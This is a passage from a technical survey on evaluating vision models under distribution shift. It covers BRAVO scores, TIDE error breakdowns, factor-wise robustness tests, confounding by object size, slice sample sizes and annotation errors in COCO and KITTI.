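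The test images include real bad weather from ACDC and real unknown objects from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The rest are Cityscapes scenes with synthetic changes: raindrops on the lens, light flares, random backgrounds in place of road and pavement, or unknown objects from 26 classes. Loiseau and colleagues made the synthetic objects by using Stable Diffusion to paint an object into part of a street scene from a text prompt. They report that 40 models' scores on these images correlated strongly with the same models' scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan.

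BRAVO calculates one score for each ability. The semantic score covers known classes and combines six measures. One is mIoU. The other five measure whether the model's confidence is high where its label is right and low where it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE), for example, is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC and FPR95 treat correctly labelled pixels as the positives. AUPR-Success is the AP for finding correct pixels by their high confidence, and AUPR-Error is the AP for finding wrong pixels by their low confidence. The semantic score is the harmonic mean of all six:

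S = 6 / (1/mIoU + 1/(1 − ECE) + 1/AUROC + 1/(1 − FPR95) + 1/AUPR-Success + 1/AUPR-Error)

The OOD score measures how well low confidence picks out the pixels of unknown objects:

O = 3 / (1/AUROC + 1/(1 − FPR95) + 1/AP)

The BRAVO index, which determines the ranking, is the harmonic mean of the two, 2SO/(S + O). These are the best entries from each team, with two of the organisers' baselines:

| Entry | Track | Semantic | OOD | BRAVO index |
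|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD | 1 | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| InternImage-OOD | 2 | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| PixOOD with DeepLabv3 | 1 | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble | 1 | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| PixOOD | 2 | 52.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| Ensemble | 2 | 64.5 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | 1 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| RbA (baseline) | 1 | 27.7 | 59.2 | 37.7 |
| PhyFea | 1 | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |

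A model with one low score gets a low harmonic mean, even if its other score is high. PhyFea has the third-best semantic score in the table but ranks last because of its low OOD score. It resembles model A, while RbA, which has a high OOD score and a low semantic score, resembles model B. The indices of PhyFea and RbA are only four points apart, so an engineer choosing between them needs the separate scores.

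Across all submissions, the correlation between the semantic and OOD scores was −0.05. This is weak evidence that accuracy in fog is unrelated to the ability to flag unknown objects such as a sofa, because the semantic score is a poor measure of accuracy. Only one of its six components is mIoU, and another, AUPR-Error, tends to fall as a model gets more accurate. A model with random confidence has an AUPR-Error equal to its share of wrong pixels, so this baseline is lower for models that make fewer mistakes.

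The winning team, from Eindhoven University of Technology, published results for seven versions of its model. Most of them use DINOv2, a network pre-trained on a large set of unlabeled images, and a linear layer that turns its features into classes. The "AP, unknown" column shows the AP for pixels of unknown objects.

| Version | mIoU | Semantic score | AP, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former decoder | 78.2 | 49.7 | 84.1 |
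| DINOv2 giant | 77.6 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| DINOv2 large, smaller patches | 76.7 | 69.8 | 81.7 |
| DINOv2 large | 75.9 | 70.8 | 76.7 |
| DINOv2 base | 71.7 | 70.5 | 70.6 |
| DINOv2 small | 66.5 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| DeiT III small | 44.9 | 62.8 | 30.0 |

The version with the Mask2Former decoder, which is more elaborate and predicts whole masks, has the highest mIoU but by far the lowest semantic score. DeiT III labels known classes much less accurately, yet its semantic score is 13 points higher than the Mask2Former version's. The Mask2Former version is also the best at flagging unknown objects, with an FPR95 of 4.5%, even though its confidence is the least reliable guide to its mistakes on known classes. At least for these models, the ability to detect unknown objects is evidently distinct from the ability to detect errors on known classes.

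When mIoU replaces the semantic score, it mostly rises with AP for unknown objects, with a correlation of 0.98 over the seven versions and 0.93 without DeiT III. The seven versions are a small family of related models, so these correlations are weak evidence about segmentation models in general. Even within the family, moving from the large to the giant DINOv2 raised mIoU by 1.7 points but lowered AP by 2.4.

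Gao and colleagues found that training a model for one of the two abilities often harmed the other. The Eindhoven results are consistent with this, because the team mainly varied the pre-trained network and didn't add training aimed at unknown objects. A better network may well improve both abilities, while specialised training on the same network improves one and harms the other. Testing this would require applying the specialised methods to each of the seven versions.

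DINOv2 small and DeiT III small have similar designs and the same linear decoder but differ in pre-training, which for DeiT III was on ImageNet-1K. Their AP scores, 58.9 and 30.0 respectively, suggest that pre-training matters a lot for noticing unknown objects. More labelled driving data did not have a similar effect, since results in the second track were no better than in the first. These results date from 2024, so newer networks may do better.

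They also raise the question of what "unknown" means for such a model. Cityscapes has no label for sofas, but DINOv2's pre-training images very probably include some. The benchmark therefore tests whether the model can tell that a sofa fits none of the 19 labels, even if it saw sofas in pre-training. *OODBench* argues that nobody can verify that a class is unseen when a vision-language model's training data is undisclosed. It instead counts objects as out of distribution if they have little to do with the main subject of the picture or appear in an unusual form.

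## Separating errors by type and by labelled condition

Suppose a detector scores 40 in clear weather and 30 in fog. An engineer can't tell from those scores what to fix, because the detector might be missing cars, drawing boxes in the wrong place or mistaking vans for cars. The boxes and class names in any detection benchmark are enough to separate these mistakes. Some benchmarks also record a condition, such as rain, or a property of each object, such as how much of it is hidden, so the engineer can compare scores across these as well.

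### Six types of detection error

*Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) sorted the most confident false positives of two detectors by cause. The causes were misplaced boxes, duplicate boxes, and confusion with a similar class, another labelled class or the background. For animal classes, 63% of one detector's errors were confusions with a similar class and 9% with the background. The scheme needed a hand-made list of similar classes, and it treated missed objects separately.

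*TIDE* (2020), by Bolya, Foley and colleagues, does not use the list, and it also covers missed objects. Its software needs only the labels and the detector's output. It first matches boxes to labelled objects as in ordinary scoring, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. It then sorts the unmatched boxes and objects into six error types, using a second IoU threshold of 0.1 to distinguish a misplaced box from one on the background.

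| Error type | Condition | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | change the class |
| Poor location | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of the right class | move the box onto the object |
| Both | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with an object of another class | delete the box |
| Duplicate | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of the right class that already has a box | delete the box |
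| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every labelled object | delete the box |
| Missed | labelled object without a match, and no wrong-class or poor-location error accounts for it | leave the object out of the count |

Finally, the software corrects all errors of one type, leaves the others in place and recalculates AP. The importance of error type o is the gain

ΔAP_o = AP_o − AP

where AP_o is the score after the correction. For missed objects, Bolya and colleagues chose not to add boxes because it's unclear what confidence a new box should have.

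Take a scene with four labelled cars, A to D, in which a detector returns five boxes with the label "car":

| Confidence | Where the box lies | IoU with the car | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | car A | 0.80 | true positive |
| 0.90 | car A again | 0.60 | duplicate |
| 0.80 | car B | 0.43 | poor location |
| 0.70 | sofa | 0 | background |
| 0.60 | car C | 0.70 | true positive |

Car D has no box, so it counts as missed. Precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.25, 0.40 up to a recall of 0.50, and zero above that, which gives an AP of 0.35. Correcting one type at a time has these effects:

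| Errors corrected | AP | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Poor location | 0.567 | 0.217 |
| Missed | 0.467 | 0.117 |
| Duplicate | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| Background | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| All four together | 1.000 | 0.650 |

The separate gains add up to only 0.383 because each correction gains more once the others have been made. Some earlier tools, including COCO's own, corrected the error types one after another and kept each correction. Those gains add up to the total gain, but each depends on the order of the corrections. Here, deleting the sofa box gains 0.025 if it comes first and 0.083 if it comes last. Bolya and colleagues therefore apply each correction separately to the original output.

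Mask R-CNN, a detector that also outlines objects, had a box AP of 61.7 on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Correcting missed objects raised AP by 7.0 points, correcting poorly located boxes by 6.2, correcting background detected as objects by 4.1, and correcting wrong classes by 3.3. At a threshold of 0.9, correcting location raised AP by 55.1 points, so error breakdowns are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

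The breakdown can also show changes that cancel out in the total. One addition to Mask R-CNN adjusts the confidence of each mask according to its predicted quality. It raised mask AP only from 58.1 to 58.3, but the loss from poor localization fell from 9.3 to 7.8 points, while the losses from wrong classes, background and missed objects all rose slightly.

Some apparent model errors are errors in the labels. Bolya and colleagues looked at Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and attributed 50 to bad annotations, such as unlabelled doughnuts. Similarly, if a benchmark has no label for sofas, a box on a sofa in the road and a box on empty road both count as background errors.

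### Missed objects and poor outlines in segmentation

Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel a class and also separates individual objects such as cars. *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) introduced a score for it, panoptic quality (PQ), that splits into two parts. A predicted segment matches a labelled one of the same class if their IoU is above 0.5. With TP matched pairs, FP unmatched predictions and FN unmatched labelled segments,

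PQ = (average IoU of the matched pairs) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

The first factor, segmentation quality, measures how well the model outlines the objects it finds. The second, recognition quality, measures how reliably it finds them.

The model in the first section that outlined five bicycles perfectly and missed twenty behind pedestrians had a pooled IoU of 0.90. Its segmentation quality is 1.00 and its recognition quality is 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33, so its PQ is also 0.33. PQ is low because it counts every segment equally, whatever its size. The split also shows that the model outlines the bicycles it detects accurately but misses others, though it doesn't show that the missed ones are all behind people.

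### Error types on shifted test sets

An engineer could run TIDE on clear and foggy images and compare how much average precision would gain from fixing each type of error. If the gain from fixing missed objects doubled in fog and the other gains stayed the same, work on box placement would probably be wasted. Recent studies of shifted images have used parts of this approach.

*WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones by day, at night and in simulation, adapts the error types to 3D detection by using distance instead of IoU. A prediction is correct if it is within 2 metres of an object of its class. An unmatched prediction is a location error if it is within 4 metres of such an object. The software counts errors above a fixed confidence threshold rather than calculating gains in AP. These counts are easier to read, but they give every counted false alarm the same weight, whatever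 its confidence.

On the benchmark's ordinary measure, two of the three detectors score 0.78 at night and the third scores 0.33. These averages exclude buses, motorcycles and pedestrians, which were absent from the night images or too rare, so comparing the night averages with an average over all seven classes would mix the effect of darkness with the effect of dropping three classes.

*SULAND v2* (2026) shows examples of surface-landmine detectors missing mines, raising false alarms, misplacing boxes and assigning wrong classes on images from unfamiliar settings. Some of the missed mines lie in shadow or are partly covered by vegetation. It would be useful to measure errors separately for each of these conditions, but selected examples can't establish how often a detector misses such mines compared with others.

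Errors can be broken down by both type and any label in the benchmark. *Are All Marine Species Created Equal?* (2025) reports TIDE's error types separately for each species in underwater detection, although not on a shifted test set. Bolya and colleagues broke errors down by object size, by correcting only the errors on objects of a given size. On COCO, the detectors HTC and TridentNet had the same losses as each other from wrong classes and from poor location, but the breakdown by size showed that TridentNet was better on medium objects and HTC on large ones.

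Without such a label, a rise in missed objects doesn't show which objects the detector misses. If missed bicycles are the only errors, TIDE gives the same breakdown whether the bicycles are far away or behind people. *Differences in Detection* (2026) addresses this by comparing two models' predictions directly and extracting those that differ. Someone still has to look at the extracted objects and work out what they have in common.

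The name of an error type can also mislead readers about its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) found that the errors TIDE labels as location errors came mostly from the component of the detector that assigns classes. For instance, a detector can produce a well-placed box internally but discard it because its class score is too low, and output a worse one instead. Improving the component that places boxes wouldn't help much in that case.

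### Changing one factor at a time

The second breakdown compares scores across labelled conditions. COCO-O's domains often change several things at once. For example, a cartoon dog can differ from a photographed one in shape, texture and background. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, tried to isolate five factors: an object's shape, its 3D pose, its texture, its context (the surroundings) and the weather. They used ten classes of rigid object and searched the web for phrases such as "car+hotdog". They discarded images in which more than one factor was unusual and kept 2,632.

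For shape and pose, they also divided existing photographs so that the shapes or poses in the test images did not occur in training. Three annotators removed any training images that looked too much like the test images.

An extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), has more images and adds occlusion. The table shows Faster R-CNN's mAP in both versions. The first version uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. The second probably averages over COCO's stricter thresholds, which would explain its lower scores. The shares are therefore easier to compare than the scores.

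| Test images | OOD-CV | Share kept | OOD-CV-v2 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6 | | 40.6 | |
| Pose | 62.4 | 86% | 30.4 | 75% |
| Shape | 61.6 | 85% | 34.9 | 86% |
| Texture | 56.3 | 78% | 34.6 | 85% |
| Weather | 50.7 | 70% | 28.3 | 70% |
| Context | 35.6 | 49% | 27.0 | 67% |
| Occlusion | not tested | | 10.0 | 25% |

Some factors clearly lower the detector's score far more than others. In the first version, an unusual context halved the score, while an unusual pose lowered it by a seventh. The order of the factors is less certain. In the second version, occlusion was by far the most harmful factor, context was hardly worse than weather, and pose was worse than texture.

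Zhao and colleagues conclude from the context result that detectors rely strongly on an object's surroundings. They also tested image classifiers. ResNet-50 lost only 6.5 points of accuracy on the same images, which they take as a sign that classifiers depend less on context. The comparison is unfair because the classifiers received crops of the objects, with most of the surroundings cut away. The small loss does suggest that the objects are not much harder to recognise. It doesn't rule out that the objects are smaller, because the classifiers received all crops at the same size.

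Weather is the main case in which the detection scores support the claim that factors amplify each other's effects when they change together. An unusual shape alone lowers the score by 11.0 points, and unusual weather alone lowers it by 21.9. If these losses simply added up, the score for both together would be 39.7, but it was 30.7. For shape and context, adding the separate losses gives an expected score of 24.6, and the detector scored 24.3. An engineer who tests rain and unusual vehicles separately could therefore underestimate the loss from unusual vehicles in rain.

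Separate scores also matter when judging a remedy. In the first version, training on repainted images raised Faster R-CNN's score on unusual contexts by 3.8 points but lowered its score on unusual shapes by 1.8. Zhao and colleagues concluded that such training helps with changes in appearance but not in geometry. In the second version, though, the same training raised the detector's scores on every factor, including shape and pose, so the earlier drop on shape may have been noise.

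### How much a factor hurts and how much it matters

A factor can be very harmful and still have little effect on the overall score if it is rare. Hoiem and colleagues labelled the objects in seven VOC classes by degree of occlusion, visible parts and viewpoint. The detectors they tested did badly on heavily hidden objects, but these were so rare that detecting them as well as unobstructed ones would have raised the overall score by at most 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. They worried that researchers might abandon a good remedy for occlusion because it barely improved the overall score.

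Their bicycle results show why the degree of occlusion matters too. One detector scored 0.68 on fully visible bicycles, 0.72 on slightly hidden ones and 0.27 on moderately hidden ones. Many bicycles in ordinary photographs are slightly hidden, so the detector had presumably learned to handle them. A label that recorded only "occluded" or "not occluded" would have grouped the easiest bicycles with much harder ones. These detectors predate deep learning, so the numbers no longer apply.

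### Weaknesses along dimensions chosen beforehand

A safety engineer may want to know whether a detector misses pedestrians in dark clothing, and a factor such as "texture" is too broad to answer that. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of properties that experts consider relevant. For pedestrians, these include age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and occlusion.

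The method scores the model as right or wrong on each labelled pedestrian. Every pedestrian has a value for each property, mostly assigned by automatic tagging. The method then searches single properties and pairs, such as "dark clothing and heavily hidden", and ranks the groups by error rate and size. For most models, a group counted as weak only if its error rate was at least 1.5 times the average. Because the search combines named properties, every group it finds has a description.

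Wrong tags make weaknesses look smaller than they are. Suppose a detector misses 30% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 10% of those in bright clothing. If 80% of the "dark" tags and 90% of the "bright" tags are right, the miss rates among tagged pedestrians are 26% and 12%. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this with

true rate for dark = (e_D × b − e_B × (1 − a)) / (a + b − 1)

where e_D and e_B are the two observed rates and a and b are the shares of correct "dark" and "bright" tags. This gives (0.26 × 0.9 − 0.12 × 0.2)/0.7, or 30%.

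The correction assumes that tagging mistakes are unrelated to the detector's mistakes, which is doubtful because a blurred figure at dusk can cause both kinds of mistake. One test of the correction used an image classifier on face photographs that already had human labels. For women in hats, the true error rate was 69%, the uncorrected estimate was 38% and the corrected estimate was 61%. For the seven highest-ranked groups, the uncorrected estimate was always too low, while the corrected estimate was too high for six of them. Overestimating the error rate is safer than underestimating it if someone checks the group afterwards.

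The table shows the group with the highest error rate among the top five for two models.

| Model and dataset | Average error rate | Error rate in the group | Share of pedestrians in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 5.7% | 22.1% | 14.2% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | 10.5% | 9.2% |

Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recur in the descriptions of both models' weak groups. Results for a third model, on railway scenes, are hard to use. The published figures for two of its groups imply different average error rates for the model, 64% and 54%. Age was its main weakness, but a manual check found that only about 42% of the "young" tags were right.

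The search can only find weaknesses tied to properties on the list. It covers missed pedestrians but not false alarms, because almost anything in a street can trigger a false alarm and the list would have to describe all of it. Its results still fit the definition of a failure slice better than an average for "night" or "rain" does, because the search compares groups of individual objects.

### Was it the rain or the smaller cars?

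Gannamaneni and colleagues removed small pedestrians before the search, partly because size affects detection so strongly that it would have obscured the effects of other factors. A comparison between weather conditions has the same problem if the objects in one condition are smaller.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 cars in dry weather and 1,000 in rain, and a detector misses these numbers of them:

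| Weather | Large cars | Missed | Small cars | Missed | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 80 (40%) | 12.0% |
| Rain | 300 | 30 (10%) | 700 | 315 (45%) | 34.5% |

The miss rate is 22.5 points higher in rain, but only 5 points higher for cars of the same size. Most of the difference arises because 70% of the cars in the rainy images are small, compared with 20% in the dry ones. Size is a confounder here because it differs between the two conditions and also affects the miss rate.

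To compare like with like, the engineer can apply the rainy miss rates to the dry mix of sizes:

adjusted miss rate = Σ_z P(miss | rain, z) × P(z | dry)

where z is the size group. The result is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.45, or 17%. Rain therefore accounts for 5 of the 22.5 points and the mix of sizes for the other 17.5.

If cars on wet roads really do stay further from the camera, the vehicle will miss about a third of them in rain, so the unadjusted rate is the better forecast. The adjusted rate helps with deciding what to fix, because more rainy training images probably wouldn't improve this detector much. Adjusting can also remove part of the effect being measured. Road spray hides parts of cars, so comparing only cars with equal visible areas would leave out some of the harm rain does.

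Average precision complicates the comparison, because it depends on how many objects there are. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the cars in each of two conditions and produces 100 false positives in each. With 1,000 cars, precision is 800/900, or 0.89. With 100 cars, it is 80/180, or 0.44, although the detector is no worse at finding cars. Hoiem and colleagues therefore replace the actual number of objects with a constant N:

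normalised precision = R × N / (R × N + F)

where R is recall and F is the number of false positives. With N = 500, precision is 0.80 in both conditions.

They also noticed that object properties were correlated. One of their detectors worked best on aeroplanes seen exactly from the side. Very small and very large aeroplanes were less often seen from the side, so part of the apparent effect of size may have been due to viewpoint. Size was the best single predictor of whether a detector would miss an object, but it accounted for only about 20% of the uncertainty.

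Dividing objects by many properties at once soon leaves too few in each group. *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals* (2023) describes an alternative that takes two groups, such as pedestrians in dark and bright clothing, and pairs individual members that are otherwise similar. If the performance gap almost disappears among the pairs, clothing probably isn't the cause. The unmatched members are then worth examining, because they may share the property that causes the gap.

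Synthetic corruptions allow the closest match, since the same object appears with and without the corruption. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, measures whether corruption makes boxes less accurate using only the people a detector finds in both versions of an image. Suppose a detector finds five nearby people with an IoU of 0.9 and five distant ones with an IoU of 0.6, an average of 0.75. In fog it loses the distant people, and the IoU for the nearby ones falls to 0.8. The average over everyone it finds rises from 0.75 to 0.80, even though the remaining boxes are less accurate. The average over only the five people found both times falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

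*AegisBench* also uses the same confidence threshold across conditions. Otherwise a detector might appear to find more people in fog only because its threshold was lower there.

In images of real rain, an engineer can match objects only on properties that someone has recorded or that software can derive from the labels. Box size is always available, but a model may miss bicycles because of something most box labels don't include, such as a person or parked car hiding the bicycle.

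## How annotation limits what a benchmark can explain

A test set may contain enough bicycles behind people to expose a weakness, but an engineer can't pick them out automatically if the labels don't mark them. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the GH-ESD method for finding failure slices, argue that benchmarks such as COCO-O and Fishyscapes measure distribution shift and anomaly detection but lack annotations that tie a failure slice to particular objects or regions.

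### What the main benchmarks record

The table compares the benchmarks from the previous sections. GESD is the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built to fill the gap.

| Benchmark | Location labels | Label for the whole image | Attributes of each object | Relations between objects | Reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-C | boxes, outlines | corruption, severity | none | none | none |
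| ACDC | class of each pixel | fog, night, rain or snow | only marks for pixels that are unclear without other images | none | none |
| COCO-O | boxes | one of six domains | none | none | none |
| COUNTS | boxes | 14 domains | none | none | none |
| OOD-CV | boxes | one unusual factor | 3D pose | none | none |
| Satellite sets | boxes | climate zone or disaster | damage to buildings, as part of the class | none | none |
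| Fishyscapes | known, unknown or void pixels | none | none | none | none |
| VOC with Hoiem's labels | boxes | none | occlusion, visible parts, viewpoint | none | none |
| GESD | boxes, outlines | none | those in the slice descriptions | in some descriptions | failure patterns that experts defined |

The claim is correct for COCO-O, Fishyscapes and most of the other benchmarks, but it concerns only the evaluation of search methods. Zhang and colleagues need slice labels to check whether a method has found the right groups. An engineer who only wants to find the groups needs less annotation. GH-ESD starts from boxes and a detector's errors, and uses a vision-language model to judge which objects fit a description. It could therefore run on COCO-O as it is, although there would be no slice labels to score the result against.

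A benchmark also probably can't record why a detector fails, because the reason depends on the detector. Experts wrote GESD's descriptions after studying the errors of five models, none newer than 2023, so a newer model may fail on groups that GESD doesn't describe. Labels for attributes and relations, such as how much of a bicycle a person hides, would stay useful for longer because they describe the image and are the same for every detector.

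Bounding boxes contain some information about how objects relate. If a bicycle's box overlaps a person's box, the bicycle may be hiding behind the person, but the person may also be riding it or standing behind it. An engineer can use such overlaps to find candidate images, then sort them by eye. Fishyscapes doesn't allow this, because its labels don't separate the people and cars around an anomalous object such as a sofa. Software can only work out the sofa's size and position from them.

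### When a domain label is enough

A domain label already defines a group that people can describe, such as "objects in fog". If the error rate there is far enough above average, the group meets the formal definition of a failure slice. Sometimes the label is all an engineer needs. For example, a company whose detector fails more often at night can send out its camera car at night to collect more training images.

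Some domains are too broad to show which condition caused a failure. COCO-O's weather domain combines rain, snow and fog, so Faster R-CNN's mAP of 25.1 there doesn't measure its performance in fog alone. Mao and colleagues also chose not to create separate domains for occlusion, small objects or poor lighting, because earlier work had studied them, but these difficulties still occur in the images. Snow covers parts of some bicycles, for example, and if a detector misses one, the label "weather" doesn't show whether the cause was the white surroundings or how little of the bicycle was visible. *COUNTS* calls its annotations fine-grained, but they are boxes. The label for its occlusion domain applies to a whole image and depends on the main object.

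A comparison of domains can also miss a serious weakness that occurs in all of them. Suppose that, whatever the weather, one bicycle in ten is behind a person, and a detector misses 80% of those bicycles and 10% of all others. The overall miss rate is then 17% in both clear weather and fog. More weather labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because each bicycle needs its own label recording whether it is behind a person.

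### How many objects a slice needs

Finer labels divide the same images into smaller groups. If a detector misses a share p of n objects, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

COCO-O's tattoo domain has 1,489 boxes over 80 classes, an average of about 19 per class. A miss rate of 50% on 19 objects has a margin of error of about 22 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 1.96² × 0.25/0.05², or about 384 objects. Doing that for all 80 classes would take more than 30,000 objects in the tattoo domain alone, but all six domains together have only 26,624.

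With all classes pooled, the 1,489 boxes give a margin of error of 2.5 points. COCO-O can therefore show fairly precisely how often a detector misses objects in tattoos, but not whether it misses tattoos of dogs more often than tattoos of cats.

Each further attribute makes this worse. The next table divides the 4,509 boxes of the weather domain evenly at every step:

| Group | Objects | Margin at a 50% miss rate |
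|---|---|---|
| All objects | 4,509 | 1.5 points |
| One class | 56 | 13 points |
| One class in fog | 19 | 22 points |
| One class in fog at one of three degrees of occlusion | 6 | 40 points |
| The same at one of three sizes | 2 | no useful estimate |

Real images are less evenly distributed, so rare combinations, which are often the interesting ones, would have even fewer objects. The formula also fails for small groups. If a detector misses none of 19 objects, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, allows a true miss rate of up to 17%.

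Even 384 objects may not be enough. Four bicycles in the same rack share the light, the camera and the crowd in front of them, so a detector will often find all four or none. If misses within each group of four have a correlation of 0.3, 384 bicycles give only as much information as about 200 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 5 points to 7. An engineer also has to compare the group with other objects before calling it a slice. Two equally large groups need about 770 objects each to estimate the difference between them with a 5-point margin.

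Searching many groups raises the number of objects needed again. Zhang and colleagues ran HiBug2, which tags objects and combines the tags, and got 183 groups from single tags, 713 from pairs and 2,770 from triples. If an engineer tested all 3,666 at the usual 5% significance level, more than 180 would look unusual by chance even if the detector had no weak groups. Keeping the chance of any false alarm to 5% means replacing 1.96 in the formula with about 4.35, which raises the 384 objects to about 1,900. Zhang and colleagues had too few cars behind trees to establish whether such cars were a failure slice for their detectors.

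### Relabelling COCO

All these margins assume correct labels. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, inspected thousands of COCO's outlines and found that many were poor. The original annotators clicked points around each object, which produced outlines with straight edges, and they could not cut a hole for the gap in a cup's handle. Some annotators drew the outline of a television straight across the figurines in front of it, while others went around them. Some images lack outlines for certain objects, or have a single outline around several bananas.

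To build COCO-ReM, the team first corrected the labels of COCO's validation images with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines an object when given a box and a few points. Software took the boxes and points from the old labels. The team checked every new outline by eye and corrected about 900 of them (2.4%) by hand. They then added missing objects from LVIS, a more thorough labelling of COCO photographs, and from models trained on LVIS. The table shows the average mask AP of four models at each stage.

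| Labels | Objects | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 36,781 | 49.6 |
| Sharper outlines only | 36,781 | 57.3 |
| Objects from LVIS added | 41,168 | 55.6 |
| Final COCO-ReM | 40,689 | 55.5 |

Sharper labels raised the score by 7.7 points with the same models and photographs. The gain came at strict IoU thresholds, and scores at 0.5 hardly changed. Much of the apparent imprecision in the models' outlines was therefore due to the labels.

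The new labels also changed the ranking of some models. Mask2Former scores below ViTDet on the original labels and above it on COCO-ReM. Singh and colleagues consider the new order correct because Mask2Former's outlines look sharper. They are probably right, but SAM generated most of the new outlines, so a model whose edges resemble SAM's may have an advantage.

For 11 of the 80 classes, including dining tables and scissors, the models scored lower on COCO-ReM than on COCO. The models had learned from COCO's training labels to include the objects on a table in the table's outline, which COCO-ReM counts as an error. Whether dining tables look like a failure slice can therefore depend on which labels the engineer uses.

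### Label faults that look like model failures

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four detection datasets by asking annotators to mark every visible object. At least 11 people then judged each object's class. The new labels cover 51,487 objects in the COCO validation images, about a quarter more than COCO-ReM has for the same images. Some of the difference is due to labelling members of groups individually.

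The table shows the errors found, as a percentage of the original number of labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a probability of at least 0.8 for their class, based on the annotators' answers.

| Dataset | Missing, all | Missing, clear | Misplaced box, all | Misplaced box, clear | Wrong class, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.5% | 2.6% |
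| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

For KITTI, a set of German street scenes, 57.4% corresponds to 22,710 missing labels, or about 36% of the 63,348 objects in the new version. If only clear objects count, 961 labels are missing. Some of the missing labels are deliberate, because KITTI marks some areas as "don't care" and leaves the objects there unlabelled.

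Missing labels can make a detector appear to fail in conditions it handles well. Suppose a test set has 100 bicycles by day and 100 at night, and a detector finds 90 of each with no false boxes. Annotators labelled all the daytime bicycles but only 80 of those at night. If 18 of the detector's 90 boxes at night are on unlabelled bicycles, they count as false positives, and its measured precision at night falls from 1.00 to 0.80. Bolya and colleagues found the same kind of annotation fault behind many of Mask R-CNN's most confident background errors.

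Missing labels can also hide a slice where the detector really does fail. Suppose a detector finds 50 of 100 bicycles that are partly hidden behind people, but annotators labelled only the 60 that were easiest to see. If the detector found 48 of those 60, its measured miss rate is 20%, while its true miss rate is 50%. This is a realistic worry because labels are least complete for the kinds of objects an engineer is most likely to suspect the detector of missing. Penquitt and colleagues report that the objects missing from the labels are mostly small, partly hidden or tightly packed. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 97 KITTI images, where corrections added 430 boxes, changed 494 and removed 41. Nearly all the added boxes were for cars, mainly ones that were far away, heavily hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

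New labels can change a detector's score considerably. These are mAP values from Penquitt and colleagues:

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |

The conclusion that rankings stay largely stable under the new labels is fair for COCO but not for KITTI, where Grounding DINO goes from far behind the other three models to well ahead of them. The other three had trained on KITTI's original labels and presumably learned to ignore the objects those labels leave out. Grounding DINO had already been detecting some of those objects, and detections that had counted as false positives became correct under the new labels.

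Loosely annotated boxes can make a detector look weak on small objects. Suppose a label extends 3 pixels too far on every side. For an object of 20 × 20 pixels, a perfect prediction has an IoU of 400/676, or 0.59, with that label, and passes only two of COCO's ten IoU thresholds. For an object of 200 × 200 pixels, the same labeling error gives an IoU of 0.94, and the prediction passes nine.

Wrong class labels are rarer, but some objects have no obvious class. Singh and colleagues found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in COCO's validation set, often with two class names for one object, such as "chair" and "couch" for an armchair. A detector that reports only a chair is then counted as missing a couch. Drawings in COCO-O have the same problem, because a few lines may suggest either a dog or a bear. Asking 11 people to label a drawing would at least reveal the disagreement. If six chose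 "dog" and five chose "bear", the drawing would be a poor test of either class.

The way a question is presented also affects annotators' answers. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class for COCO's kitchen objects raised that class's average share of the votes by 16.8 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the excess to 7.2 points. They found no such bias on KITTI. COCO-O's annotators may have been biased in the same way if they knew the search term used to find a picture.

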